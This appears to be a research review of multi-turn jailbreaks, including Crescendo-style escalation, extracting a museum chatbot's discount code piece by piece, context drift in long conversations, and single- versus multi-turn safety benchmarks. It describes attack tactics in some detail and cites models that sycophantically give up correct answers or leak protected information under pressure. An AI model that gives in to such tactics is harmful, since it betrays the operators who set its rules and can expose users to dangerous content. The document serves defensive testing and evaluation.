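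Sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks may still share a remedy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applied the same training methods to both. With one method, the share of answers in which a small model, Gemma 2 2B, avoided sycophancy rose from 48.9% to 64.0%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 61.0% to 58.6%. The two problems may still have different causes, however, so developers who want to know whether a model's refusals withstand persuasion need to test those refusals directly.

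### Why a model must still accept corrections

Training a model to resist misleading persuasion can also make it ignore valid corrections. Tan and colleagues rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for resisting such persuasion. On the safety questions, the share of correct answers it gave up fell from 94.2% to 0.7%, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when the user was right also fell, from 71.7% to 1.2%.

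The next version also included examples in which the user was right and the model should agree. It gave up 14.0% of its correct safety answers and accepted 70.3% of valid corrections, which is a far better balance. It worked less well on factual questions, where the model still gave up 73.5% of its correct answers.

Deferring to a user and learning from one are similar behaviours, which is part of the difficulty. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a user's view with how often they took up useful new information from the context. Across open-weight models, whose parameters are public, the two rates correlated at 0.90. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) found that the two behaviours rely on overlapping parts of the network, so methods that reduce one often reduce the other. The overlap varied between models and tasks,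 so training may be able to partly separate them.

Instructions can help a little in the meantime. In Keough's audit, a short instruction to put truth above agreement reduced the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16 and worked better than an elaborate checklist in seven of the eight models. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to be cautious and open to correct information improved its behaviour in both directions on Tan and colleagues' safety questions, but made almost no difference on the factual ones.

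A model's response to pressure should depend on whether the user has given it anything new to check. If a visitor, even a rude one, tells the museum's chatbot that it has added up the ticket prices wrongly, it should add them up again, as Sonnet 4.6 did with its arithmetic. If she insists for the fifth time that it should trust her with the code, she has added nothing relevant to the museum's instruction, and the chatbot can kindly refuse again.

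## Context shifts and gradual escalation

The visitor can also get the discount code by asking a series of questions, without claiming, pretending, arguing or pleading. The chatbot would answer each question if asked separately, and the earlier ones can change how it interprets the last one.

The subject may drift gradually. She asks about the current exhibition, then its catalogue, then ordering the catalogue online, then how staff orders differ from everyone else's. Each question is close to the one before it, so the subject never clearly changes, but by the end the conversation is about the staff checkout, where a question about the code is on topic.

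She can also refer back to the chatbot's own words. If the chatbot has explained how a staff order works and mentioned that the last step needs a code, she can ask it to fill in that step. Her message contains nothing suspicious for a filter to match, because its meaning comes from the chatbot's reply. A chatbot can't ignore such references, since people constantly ask it to shorten "that" or expand "the second one".

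She can instead split the code into parts that look trivial. She asks how long it is, whether it starts with a letter and whether it contains the year the museum opened. With enough answers, she can put the code together herself. Because no reply contains the whole code, a judge that searches each reply for the sixteen characters would record no failure. Li and colleagues note that in other attacks of this kind, the model assembles the parts in its own reasoning.

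Honest conversations have the same features. A real new employee would also move gradually from questions about the exhibition to questions about the till, refer to earlier answers and ask about one detail at a time.

### Crescendo

Gradual escalation became widely known through Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, all then at Microsoft, introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). They presented the paper at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

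In a Crescendo attack, the attacker opens with a general question related to the goal, then repeatedly asks the model to develop something from its latest reply until it writes what it would have refused at the start. Many older jailbreaks contained recognisable malicious text, so a company could filter them once they became known. Crescendo's messages look like ordinary questions, and the model writes the harmful material.

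Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one later. The comparison fits the pattern well, but a language model may just be continuing the text it was given.

The researchers first carried out the attack by hand on seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. It succeeded in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task, although in two of them a separate filter then caught the output. They made up to four attempts per task. When a model declined, they usually edited the question and sent it again, or started a new chat if the website didn't allow editing, to keep the refusal out of the context. The result shows that a skilled person could nearly always find a way to make the attack work, but it doesn't show that a typical attempt would succeed.

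The researchers then automated the attack by having GPT-4 write each question in response to the target's last answer and change its approach after a refusal. On 50 harmful requests from a standard collection, the automated version succeeded in 56.2% of attempts against GPT-4, compared with 22.0% to 40.0% for four rival methods. Against Gemini Pro, it succeeded in 82.6% of attempts, compared with 24.0% to 42.4%.

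The paper's abstract reports Crescendo's advantage as 29–61% on GPT-4 and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. These figures are easy to misread because they are the gap in success rates divided by Crescendo's own rate. In percentage points, its lead was 16 to 34 on GPT-4 and 40 to 59 on Gemini Pro. Its lead over the best rival was much smaller when measured by the share of requests on which a method worked at least once, at 98% against 86% on GPT-4 and 100% against 92% on Gemini Pro. An attacker who can keep trying therefore gains less from choosing Crescendo.

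Comparisons like this also depend on the test conditions. *MT-JailBench* tested Crescendo and four other multi-turn attacks under shared limits on turns and retries, and their ranking changed substantially when the limits or the judge changed. With both fixed, most of the remaining variation came from how each attack wrote its messages, while its procedures for rewording a refused message or restarting the conversation mattered less.

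Russinovich and Salem describe small experiments on Llama 2 70B that show how the build-up works. In one, the attacker used three requests to try to get a paragraph containing a strong swear word. The full sequence succeeded 99.9% of the time, but only 17.3% without the opening request. The last request referred to the word as "it". When the researchers named the word in the last request instead, success fell below 1%, although the meaning hadn't changed and the model had already discussed the word.

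In another experiment, the researchers added a reply from a successful attack to the context one sentence at a time and measured how likely the model was to begin its next reply with agreement. This probability remained high even after they removed the most influential sentence. The effect seems to come from the text as a whole, so a defender couldn't stop it by deleting one bad line. The experiments cover only a few examples of a mild offence, swearing, on a model from 2023, but they are unusually direct evidence that referring back to the model's own words can help an attack succeed.

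### Whether length or order does the work

A staged conversation is longer than a direct request, so it might succeed because of its length or because of the order of its requests. Accumulated text might weaken safety behaviour whatever it contains, perhaps because the system prompt becomes a smaller part of what the model reads. Order might matter because each request changes what the next appears to mean. The museum could end every chat after ten turns if length were the problem, but a visitor relying on order might need only four, and the limit would then mostly inconvenience teachers planning a school trip.

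Li and colleagues tested these explanations in their August 2026 survey. In one experiment, they sent the same harmful requests to four models in three ways. The direct version was a single message. In the repeated version, the attacker slightly reworded the request after each refusal and sent it again, up to a fixed number of times. The staged version was about as long as the repeated one but started with safe, related topics and moved to more sensitive ones. The table shows the attack success rates.

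| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Staged conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request added between 2 and 6 percentage points, while staging added between 39 and 62, so persistence alone doesn't explain the success of staged conversations. The experiment is a weaker test of whether length explains it, because repetition fills the context with refusals of the same request. Those refusals give the model a strong pattern to continue, which a long, pleasant conversation doesn't.

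Their other experiment partly avoids this problem. Before the final harmful question, the attacker asked a fixed number of preparatory questions, each rated for maliciousness. These questions either became steadily more malicious, stayed mild or came in random order.

| Model | Steadily more malicious | Mild throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
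| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Escalation had the highest or joint-highest success rate on every model, but its advantage was often small. It tied with mild questions on both versions of Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, and with random order on Mistral. The average success rate over the seven models was 89% for escalation, 77% for mild questions and 60% for random order.

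Escalation worked clearly better than mild questions only on Llama 3, by 36 percentage points, and Gemma 2, by 24. Li and colleagues also report a pronounced difference on ChatGLM, but the gap was 8 points. Every rate in the table is an even number, which suggests about 50 final questions per model, so 8 points would be only four questions.

Conversation length alone does not explain the Vicuna results, because the conversations in random order had just as many turns and usually failed. They probably failed because a very malicious question near the start draws a refusal, which then stays in the context, while mild questions draw none. If so, an attacker facing Vicuna had to avoid early refusals but gained nothing from making each request worse than the last. Llama 3 and Gemma 2, however, seem to have responded to the escalation itself.

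Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that their results are consistent with order having some effect beyond that of the amount of text. The results don't rule out an effect of length. The cleanest test would be to put an equally long, entirely innocent conversation on another subject before the harmful request, and neither experiment did this.

Longer attacks tend to succeed more often. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a large collection of multi-turn jailbreaks, the gap in success between multi-turn and single-turn versions grew with the number of turns. But a six-turn attack contains both more preparation and more text than a two-turn attack, so this comparison can't separate the two explanations either.

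Some turns may also be unnecessary. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, removed the opening messages from successful attacks and found that, on average, about half of the messages were enough to reach the same result. The early turns may still have helped the attacker find the later ones.

Li and colleagues' two experiments tested only models from 2024 or earlier, and evidence about newer models is mixed. A preparatory question made models more compliant in Meincke and colleagues' experiment but less compliant in Jordan's.

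Newer models can also fail without any build-up. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an automated attacker held five conversations with each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the fifteen ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round, when the attacker gave the request an academic or technical purpose. In the fourth, GPT-5.2 refused the first version of the request but failed after the attacker changed its approach. The sample is far too small to compare the models, and the attacking model sometimes refused to attack, which made Gemini's test easier. But the results show that a model can fail a multi-turn test for reasons unrelated to the multiple turns.

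### What happens inside the model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers that depends on all the text before it. The same sentence therefore has a different internal representation in a history lesson than in a threatening letter. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* used this property to study how a Crescendo conversation changes a model's representation of its own prohibited reply, and found that this representation ended up closer to those of harmless examples than to those of harmful ones.

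The researchers took five successful attacks on Llama 3 8B and kept the final reply in each unchanged. They varied only how many of the preceding turns the model read before it, and counted the tokens in the reply that their classifier labeled harmful. The count tended to fall as they included more turns. The sharpest drop usually came when they restored just one earlier turn, though one of the five conversations didn't follow this pattern. The count rose again when they replaced the whole history with a direct request for the same content. Since the reply never changed, the difference must have come from the text before it.

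Two variations help show which part of that text matters. In one, the researchers pasted the conversation up to the final reply into a single user message. The results were almost the same, so the effect doesn't depend on real turn-taking or on the model having written the earlier replies. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that speaker labels have little influence on how a model represents text. The number of turns may therefore matter less than their content.

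In the other variation, they hid the model's earlier replies while it processed the final one. This made more of the final reply look harmful in some conversations but made little difference in others. These results suggest that the user's harmless-looking questions sometimes account for most of the attack's effect, whereas Crescendo's inventors emphasise the model's own words.

The study also tested a version of the model with a defence called circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to represent harmful output. In earlier tests, this defence had reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% against the ordinary model. Both Crescendo figures are approximate, because the automated judge didn't always agree with the researchers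 about which attacks had succeeded. Still, the large gap between single-turn and multi-turn results makes sense if the defence responds to harmful representations and the model represents Crescendo's output as benign.

The main weakness of this explanation is the classifier, which the researchers trained on isolated exchanges, so it may partly respond to some other difference between those exchanges and a long conversation. The researchers acknowledge this and that they studied only one kind of attack.

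A later study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), suggests that harm remains detectable in the model's internal activity. It compared the internal states of three small models during harmless conversations and during three attacks, including Crescendo. The states were measured at the end of the user's message, before the model replied. Attacks became easier to distinguish from harmless conversations as the conversations went on. Removing the earlier turns generally made them harder to distinguish, so part of the information came from the history.

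However, the internal pattern that distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones was only weakly related to the pattern that distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. A model may therefore represent a conversation as harmful with little effect on whether it refuses. Chowdhury and colleagues found a similar gap with fictional and professional frames.

The two studies of multi-turn attacks don't necessarily conflict. One examined the reply with a classifier trained on single exchanges, and the other examined the user's message with measurements partly from whole conversations. Signs of harm could be present before the reply even if a detector trained on isolated messages misses them.

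Husieva and Alvarez's result is less surprising than it may seem. As they point out, later messages in an attack are often more explicit, which would make the harm easier to detect. They also derived their most successful measurement from final turns, so it should work best near the end. Both studies report only correlations. Neither changed the model's representation of harm during a conversation to see whether the model would then refuse, which would be much stronger evidence about the cause.

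### Drift without an attacker

The visitor may not be trying to manipulate the museum's chatbot. If she spends an hour sincerely telling it why culture should be free, it could become more likely to offer discounts, even though she never asked for one.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* looked for this kind of change. The researchers asked models for their views, gave them a task, and then asked the same questions again. In the most striking result, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion with another model that deliberately argued the opposite side, so this isn't an example of unprompted drift. The discussions covered moral dilemmas and requests that one of the two models had refused.

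The results from tasks without a persuader are more relevant. Six models read political and historical works of up to 80,000 words, or researched the same subjects online. The researchers then repeated 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control and single-use plastics. The table shows how many of the models' stated beliefs changed.

| Model | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
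| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |

Research probably had less effect than reading because the models mostly collected short excerpts and summaries, while the reading task put the long texts themselves in the context. When a task required the models to pick an action that implied a political position, between 8.1% and 25.6% of their choices also changed afterwards.

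Some of these changes may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But the models' stated views generally moved towards the politics of the text they had read, which is better evidence that the text influenced them. Longer extracts from conservative works generally produced larger shifts, while progressive works tended to have their effect early or not at all. The researchers think the models had more room to move in a conservative direction because most of their initial answers were progressive.

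They also tried to find out which sentences caused the shift in Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Blanking out the sentences most relevant to each survey question, up to 200 of them, didn't consistently reduce the shift, and giving the models only those sentences didn't reliably reproduce it. The broader framing of a text may therefore matter more than any particular fact or argument. This conclusion is tentative because the check covered only ten questions and six works, but the finding resembles Russinovich and Salem's result after they removed the most influential sentence.

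"Without a persuader" also needs some qualification, because many political books are written to persuade, even if nobody chose them to influence a chatbot. The study is good evidence that ordinary reading can alter a model's later answers and choices, but only indirect evidence about safety, because a changed answer about plastics doesn't show that a model would also give up a refusal.

In August 2025, after people had used ChatGPT during acute mental health crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges. As a conversation grows, the company said, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many messages.

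The people in such conversations need help and usually aren't trying to manipulate anything. OpenAI didn't explain exactly why the safeguards weaken. Persona drift may contribute, as in Lu and colleagues' therapy-like conversations, and so may the pressure to agree and comfort that many users create without meaning to. OpenAI's statement describes its own experience and gives no failure rate, but the company can observe far more long conversations than any outside researcher and had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

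OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a plan to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. The company's tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported that the company's latest models maintained over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI based these on real situations and chose ones in which a model was likely to fail, so the failure rate can't be applied to ordinary long chats. In a comparison it also published, the updated GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor, and its reliability declined less as conversations grew longer. OpenAI wrote the test, trained the model and estimated the score, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test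 would provide, but it does suggest that training can reduce the decline.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes a further update in May 2026, explains that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something else after signs of distress or harmful intent. OpenAI trained the model to treat such signs as a reason for caution, whereas Crescendo uses earlier messages to make a harmful request look routine.

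In long single conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after, so the first figure could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. (The update also covers risks that emerge across separate chats.)

Earlier messages are hard to use for judging risk because most of them are harmless. A model that treats every sad remark as a warning would refuse harmless requests for the rest of the conversation. A model that becomes less cautious as the user becomes familiar would repeat the failure OpenAI described in 2025. OpenAI reports that the update caused no meaningful loss of quality in everyday chats, but it still calls recognising risks that emerge over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

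## Why single-turn tests miss these failures

Before putting its chatbot online, the museum might send it several hundred messages asking for the discount code, each in a new chat, and count how often it gives the code away. Many of the best-known safety benchmarks work this way. Conley and Chang point out that HarmBench covers 510 harmful behaviours using only single-turn exchanges, and that AILuminate has more than 43,000 test prompts but no conversations. A chatbot could pass every such test and still give the code to the visitor who began by asking about the till.

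### What a single message leaves out

A single-turn test can't detect a request that no single message contains, such as the visitor's attempt to collect the code piece by piece. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), four of the tested models never failed the basic single-turn test. When the attacker split harmful requests over four turns, these models' failure rates ranged from 5.0% for OLMo 3.1 to 75.7% for DeepSeek-R1, even with a monitor checking the sequence of messages. A company comparing only their single-turn scores would have had no reason to prefer OLMo.

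A single-turn tester also can't react to a refusal. *MT-JailBench* lists the decisions that success in a conversation depends on: what to send, how to use the model's replies, when to retry, when to change direction and when to stop. The museum's tester records a refusal and moves on to the next prompt, whereas a real visitor who reads that the code is only for staff can reply that she works in the shop.

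Models respond differently to such follow-ups. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical safety, found that GPT-4.1 mini gave unsafe replies to 34.8% of opening messages and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.8%. By the fourth turn, GPT-4.1 mini's rate had risen to 78.8% and Claude's had fallen to 4.1%. Claude explicitly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth, so the earlier turns seem to have made it more suspicious. The exact size of the gap is less reliable, because some of the attacking models refused to attack. As the attacker, Claude Sonnet refused in 8% of second turns and 54% of fourth turns.

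Finally, testing each message only once understates what a persistent user can achieve. Suppose the museum's chatbot leaks the code in 2% of independent attempts. It would pass 98% of a single-turn test, but a visitor who tried 35 times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting the code. The museum can measure this by sending each test message many times, without holding any conversations.

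### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

Conley and Chang's May 2026 study gives single-turn and multi-turn results for the same 15 models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn test, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, included 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model. The models ran without the system prompts and filters that a finished product might add.

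GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of the single prompts and 24.68% of the multi-turn attacks. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from 18.10% to 73.35%, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite's fell from 34.05% to 7.89%, the lowest multi-turn rate of all.

Conley and Chang calculate approximate 95% margins of error with the standard formula for a proportion:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of attempts. This gives about ±0.7 points for GPT-5.4, ±1.7 for Gemini and ±2.1 for Nova 2 Lite on the single-turn rates, and about ±3.9, ±4.0 and ±2.4, in the same order, on the multi-turn rates.

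The multi-turn margins are probably too narrow. The formula assumes that every attack is independent, but each conversation accounts for nearly five attacks, which may tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, each conversation would count as only one observation, and the margins would grow to about ±9 points for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and ±5 for Nova 2 Lite. Even then, chance couldn't explain any of the three changes. The small number of conversations matters more for finer comparisons, because most combinations of model and topic have only five attacks, so a single success changes the rate by 20 points.

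The Nova result shows a more serious problem with the comparison. An attacker who can hold a conversation can also open it with any message that works alone, so extra turns can't make a model harder to attack. Nova 2 Lite's lower multi-turn rate must therefore come from differences between the two sets of attacks. The single-turn set includes techniques that worked unusually well across the 15 models, such as "imposter AI", which succeeded 37.50% of the time, and Nova 2 Lite may be weak against some of these. Differences between the two sets could also have inflated the increases for GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

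The study therefore can't show how much the extra turns added, but it does show that a model's single-turn score can be a poor predictor of its multi-turn score. GPT-5.4 failed about a twelfth as often as Nova 2 Lite on single prompts, but three times as often on multi-turn attacks.

Single-turn tests can also understate the effect of a model setting. When Conley and Chang turned on step-by-step reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, its single-turn rate fell by about 10 percentage points, from 34.15% to 23.98%, while its multi-turn rate fell by about 45 points, from 88.30% to 43.47%.

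Cisco has a commercial interest in these results. In its summary of the study, it argues that protection has to move outside the model and says the findings are meant to inform products such as its own AI Defense. Its team also chose the prompts, partly for their high success rates, and Conley and Chang used the existing success labels without rechecking them. This is a reason to want the same comparison from someone who doesn't sell a defence, but it doesn't make the figures wrong. The study also prominently reports the Nova results, which complicate the case for multi-turn danger.

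Press coverage in July 2026 made the figures sound more specific than they are. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reported success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models. The number of models, the five companies and both rates match the May study, so the article is almost certainly reporting the same measurements. Those rates cover all the study's topics, including profanity and bomb threats. The 88% rate was for Grok without reasoning.

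Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, the article also describes a demonstration in which Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. This may be separate work. The article gives no number of attempts and little detail about the method, so the demonstration is evidence that such failures happen but doesn't establish how often. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's internal tests had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance.

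### Are extra turns just extra tries?

A sceptic could say that multi-turn attacks succeed more often only because the attacker gets more chances. If one try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵

The last column of the table applies this formula to the single-turn rates in Cisco's study.

| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate | Calculated rate for five tries |
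|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 63.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | 74.6% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 87.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | 87.6% |

At face value, the objection accounts for much of the increase. Five tries would produce nearly all of it for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Grok without reasoning, about four fifths of it for Gemini, and about half of it for GPT-5.4.

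However, the formula gives an upper estimate of what retries can achieve, because it assumes that every prompt has the same chance of success. Suppose half of the prompts work on Gemini 36.2% of the time and the other half never work. The average is still 18.1%, but five tries at each prompt would succeed on only 44.7% of them, because retrying the impossible half achieves nothing. If some prompts always worked and the rest never did, five tries would do no better than one. In general, for prompts with success rates p_i and an average rate p̄:

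average of [1 − (1 − p_i)⁵] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)⁵

The two sides are equal only when all the prompts are equally likely to work. Retries within one conversation may do even worse, because each refusal stays in the context. In the survey's comparison of repeated and staged requests, repetition added only 2 to 6 points.

The multi-turn rates for GPT-5.4 and Gemini both exceeded this upper estimate by at least 10 points, but that doesn't prove that spreading an attack over several turns achieves something retries can't. The formula describes repeated use of the single-turn prompts, and the multi-turn attackers used different ones. Nova 2 Lite's multi-turn rate was almost 80 points below its calculated rate, so differences between the prompt sets can easily outweigh a 10-point gap. The choice of five tries is also somewhat arbitrary. With ten, the calculated rate for GPT-5.4 would be 24.3%, almost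 exactly its multi-turn rate.

*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 35% of the time in one turn and 86% of the time within five. Five independent tries at 35% would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so these two numbers alone don't show that the model's defences eroded over time. The paper attributes the increase to that erosion and to gradual steering.

DeepSeek-R1's result in *Breaking the Assumptions* is much harder to explain by retries. The model failed none of 100 single-turn tests. Even if its true failure rate were 3%, about the highest that is plausible after 100 passes, at least one of four tries would succeed only 11.5% of the time, far below the observed 75.7%. Splitting the request must have helped more than resending the original attack would have. But splitting it also changed the attack itself, so the difference can't be attributed to the number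 of messages alone.

Extra turns may also help attackers mostly with a few techniques. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether AI payment agents would make unauthorized transfers. At three of its difficulty levels, attacks using forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Claims of authority succeeded 5 times in 18,885 single-turn attempts and 13 times in 17,666 multi-turn attempts. Success rates for the other four categories of attack barely changed.

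The combined success rate for the six categories was about 14 times higher over several turns than in one. Forged receipts account for 112 of the 130 multi-turn successes, so the combined rate is weak evidence that conversation makes attacks much more dangerous in general. These results come from one domain and count completed transfers, not refusals, but they are a good reason for researchers to report the effect of turns separately for each technique.

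A multi-turn test can also count failures that needed no conversation, as the first-round jailbreaks in *ADVERSA* showed. At the hardest level for the defender in *APort Vault*, the prompt told the model to make the transfer, and 51.6% of the multi-turn runs ended in a transfer on the first turn. In *MultiTurnPSB*, about half of the second messages from one attacking model only restated the request, yet they still drew unsafe replies from GPT-4.1 mini. To find out what the conversation contributed, testers need to record the turn at which the model failed and what the attacker had tried by then.

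### The same content in one message or several

A fairer comparison keeps the words the same and changes only how the attacker delivers them. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) did this with harmful requests written in a simple word code. One version put the key to the code and the coded request into a single message. The other sent the same text in pieces, most of which looked harmless. The researchers hand-labelled the results of 382 prompts on eight models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

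The average success rates were close, at 21.0% for one message and 24.1% for several, but the two formats often succeeded with different prompts. Among the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only in a single message. With GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only in a single message, and the rest worked in both formats.

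Some of this difference could be chance, because the researchers ran each prompt only once in each format. If a prompt works half the time, two identical runs will disagree in two thirds of the cases where at least one succeeds. Frequent disagreement is therefore weak evidence that the format matters. The imbalance on Claude 3 Opus is more persuasive, because attacks that worked only in the multi-turn format were five times as common as those that worked only in the single-turn format. But those percentages correspond to five twelfths and one twelfth, so they may come from as few as 12 successful attacks.

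Gibbs and colleagues also found that models sometimes failed to decode the request, so some attacks failed for reasons unrelated to safety. Among the attacks that the model decoded, 28.7% succeeded when sent in one message and 36.1% when split over several. This suggests that splitting the text may help attackers somewhat more with a capable model, although each figure covers a slightly different set of prompts.

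Filters also gave different results in the two formats. One commercial-style filter running on GPT-4 stopped every multi-turn attack but missed 51.8% of the single-message versions. It got its perfect multi-turn score by blocking nearly everything, including 96.1% of entirely harmless coded conversations. Testing it in only one format would have been misleading.

The experiment fixed the pieces of the request in advance, and the attacker ignored the model's replies. The results therefore show the effect of spreading a request over several messages, but not what an attacker gains by reading a refusal and changing course.

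### What people achieve in conversation

Li, Han and colleagues collected their 537 human jailbreaks in 2024 by letting people adapt their approach freely. Experienced red teamers chatted with models protected by four defences, all built on Llama 3 8B, and tried to get answers to 240 harmful requests. Up to three people worked on each request, for 30 minutes each, without seeing what the others had tried. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the apparent successes.

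The researchers compared these results with six automated attacks. The table covers the three defences on which they ran both.

| Defence | Human conversations | Best single automated attack | At least one of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (a circuit-breaker method) | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

People also succeeded on 70.4% of the requests against Cygnet, a closed defence whose developers had reported that no automated attacks succeeded. Cygnet therefore looked stronger than RR in automated tests but did worse against people. The two Cygnet figures aren't directly comparable, though, because its developers ran the automated attacks in the earlier study under their own conditions.

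The gap between people and automated attacks is large and important, especially since two of the automated methods had access to the models' internal workings and the people did not. But it doesn't measure the effect of multiple turns, because people also had time to think, up to three of them could work on a request, and they may be better than the automated methods at writing persuasive messages of any length. A group of red teamers limited to one message per chat would have helped separate the effect of turns from these other advantages. Li, Han and colleagues also urge caution in comparing the human and automated rates.

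Time also seems to have mattered. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The researchers also attacked a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology, a method called unlearning. Red teamers without a technical background in the subject struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the limit on each attempt and stopped after a total of 240 hours. People then recovered the answers to 51.2% of the questions, compared with 25.6% for the six automated attacks combined. A short time limit might have made the unlearning look much more effective.

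### Conversations condensed into one message

If a jailbreak works because it is spread over several turns, it should lose its effect when its messages are combined into one. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One-Shot is Enough* with the 537 human jailbreaks. They combined only the user's messages from each conversation into a single prompt, using three layouts, and compared these prompts with the original conversations on four models from 2024.

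| Model | Original conversation | Condensed, by layout | Condensed, best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |

The paper's abstract gives success rates of 70.6% to 95.9%, up to 17.5 points higher than the original conversations. Those figures come from the last column, which compares the best of three attempts with a single run of the conversation, so the extra-tries problem recurs, this time in favour of the single message. When each layout is counted separately, the condensed prompts did better than the conversations in six of the twelve comparisons and worse in the other six.

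That is still striking, since the condensed prompts had no model replies to build on and less than half as much text. But they often drew less harmful replies, with a smaller share receiving the maximum harmfulness score in ten of the twelve comparisons. On GPT-4o mini, the share fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter, let through 66.1% of the original conversations but 56.6% to 58.5% of the condensed prompts, depending on the layout. Only the best-of-three score, 71.0%, supports the paper's claim that condensing makes it easier to evade such filters.

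Some tactics seem to need multiple turns. Ha and colleagues found that telling the model to continue from its own refusal tended to lose its effect in a single message, which makes sense because the model hasn't refused anything yet. Tactics that bury the request among irrelevant instructions often became more effective, since crowding everything into one message helps hide the request.

The test also put multi-turn attacks at some disadvantage. All 537 conversations had already succeeded, but against different models, and Ha and colleagues replayed them without changing the user's messages. A person talking to GPT-4o would have read its replies and adjusted, which is the main advantage of having multiple turns.

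The experiment does show that many attacks need a conversation only while someone is developing them. A red teamer uses the model's replies to learn which framing it accepts and which words make it refuse. Once she has a sequence that works, much of its effect comes from the text and remains without the exchange. This fits Wei, Lee and Erichson's finding that about half of the messages in a successful attack were enough to reach the same result.

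A single message can therefore reproduce many multi-turn failures, but a tester usually has to discover them in conversation first. If a red teamer gets the museum's code after ten turns, the museum can condense her messages into one prompt and, with little effort, run it many times after each chatbot update. A refusal shows that the chatbot now resists that wording. The next visitor will read the refusal and try something else, so the museum also needs testers who can do the same.

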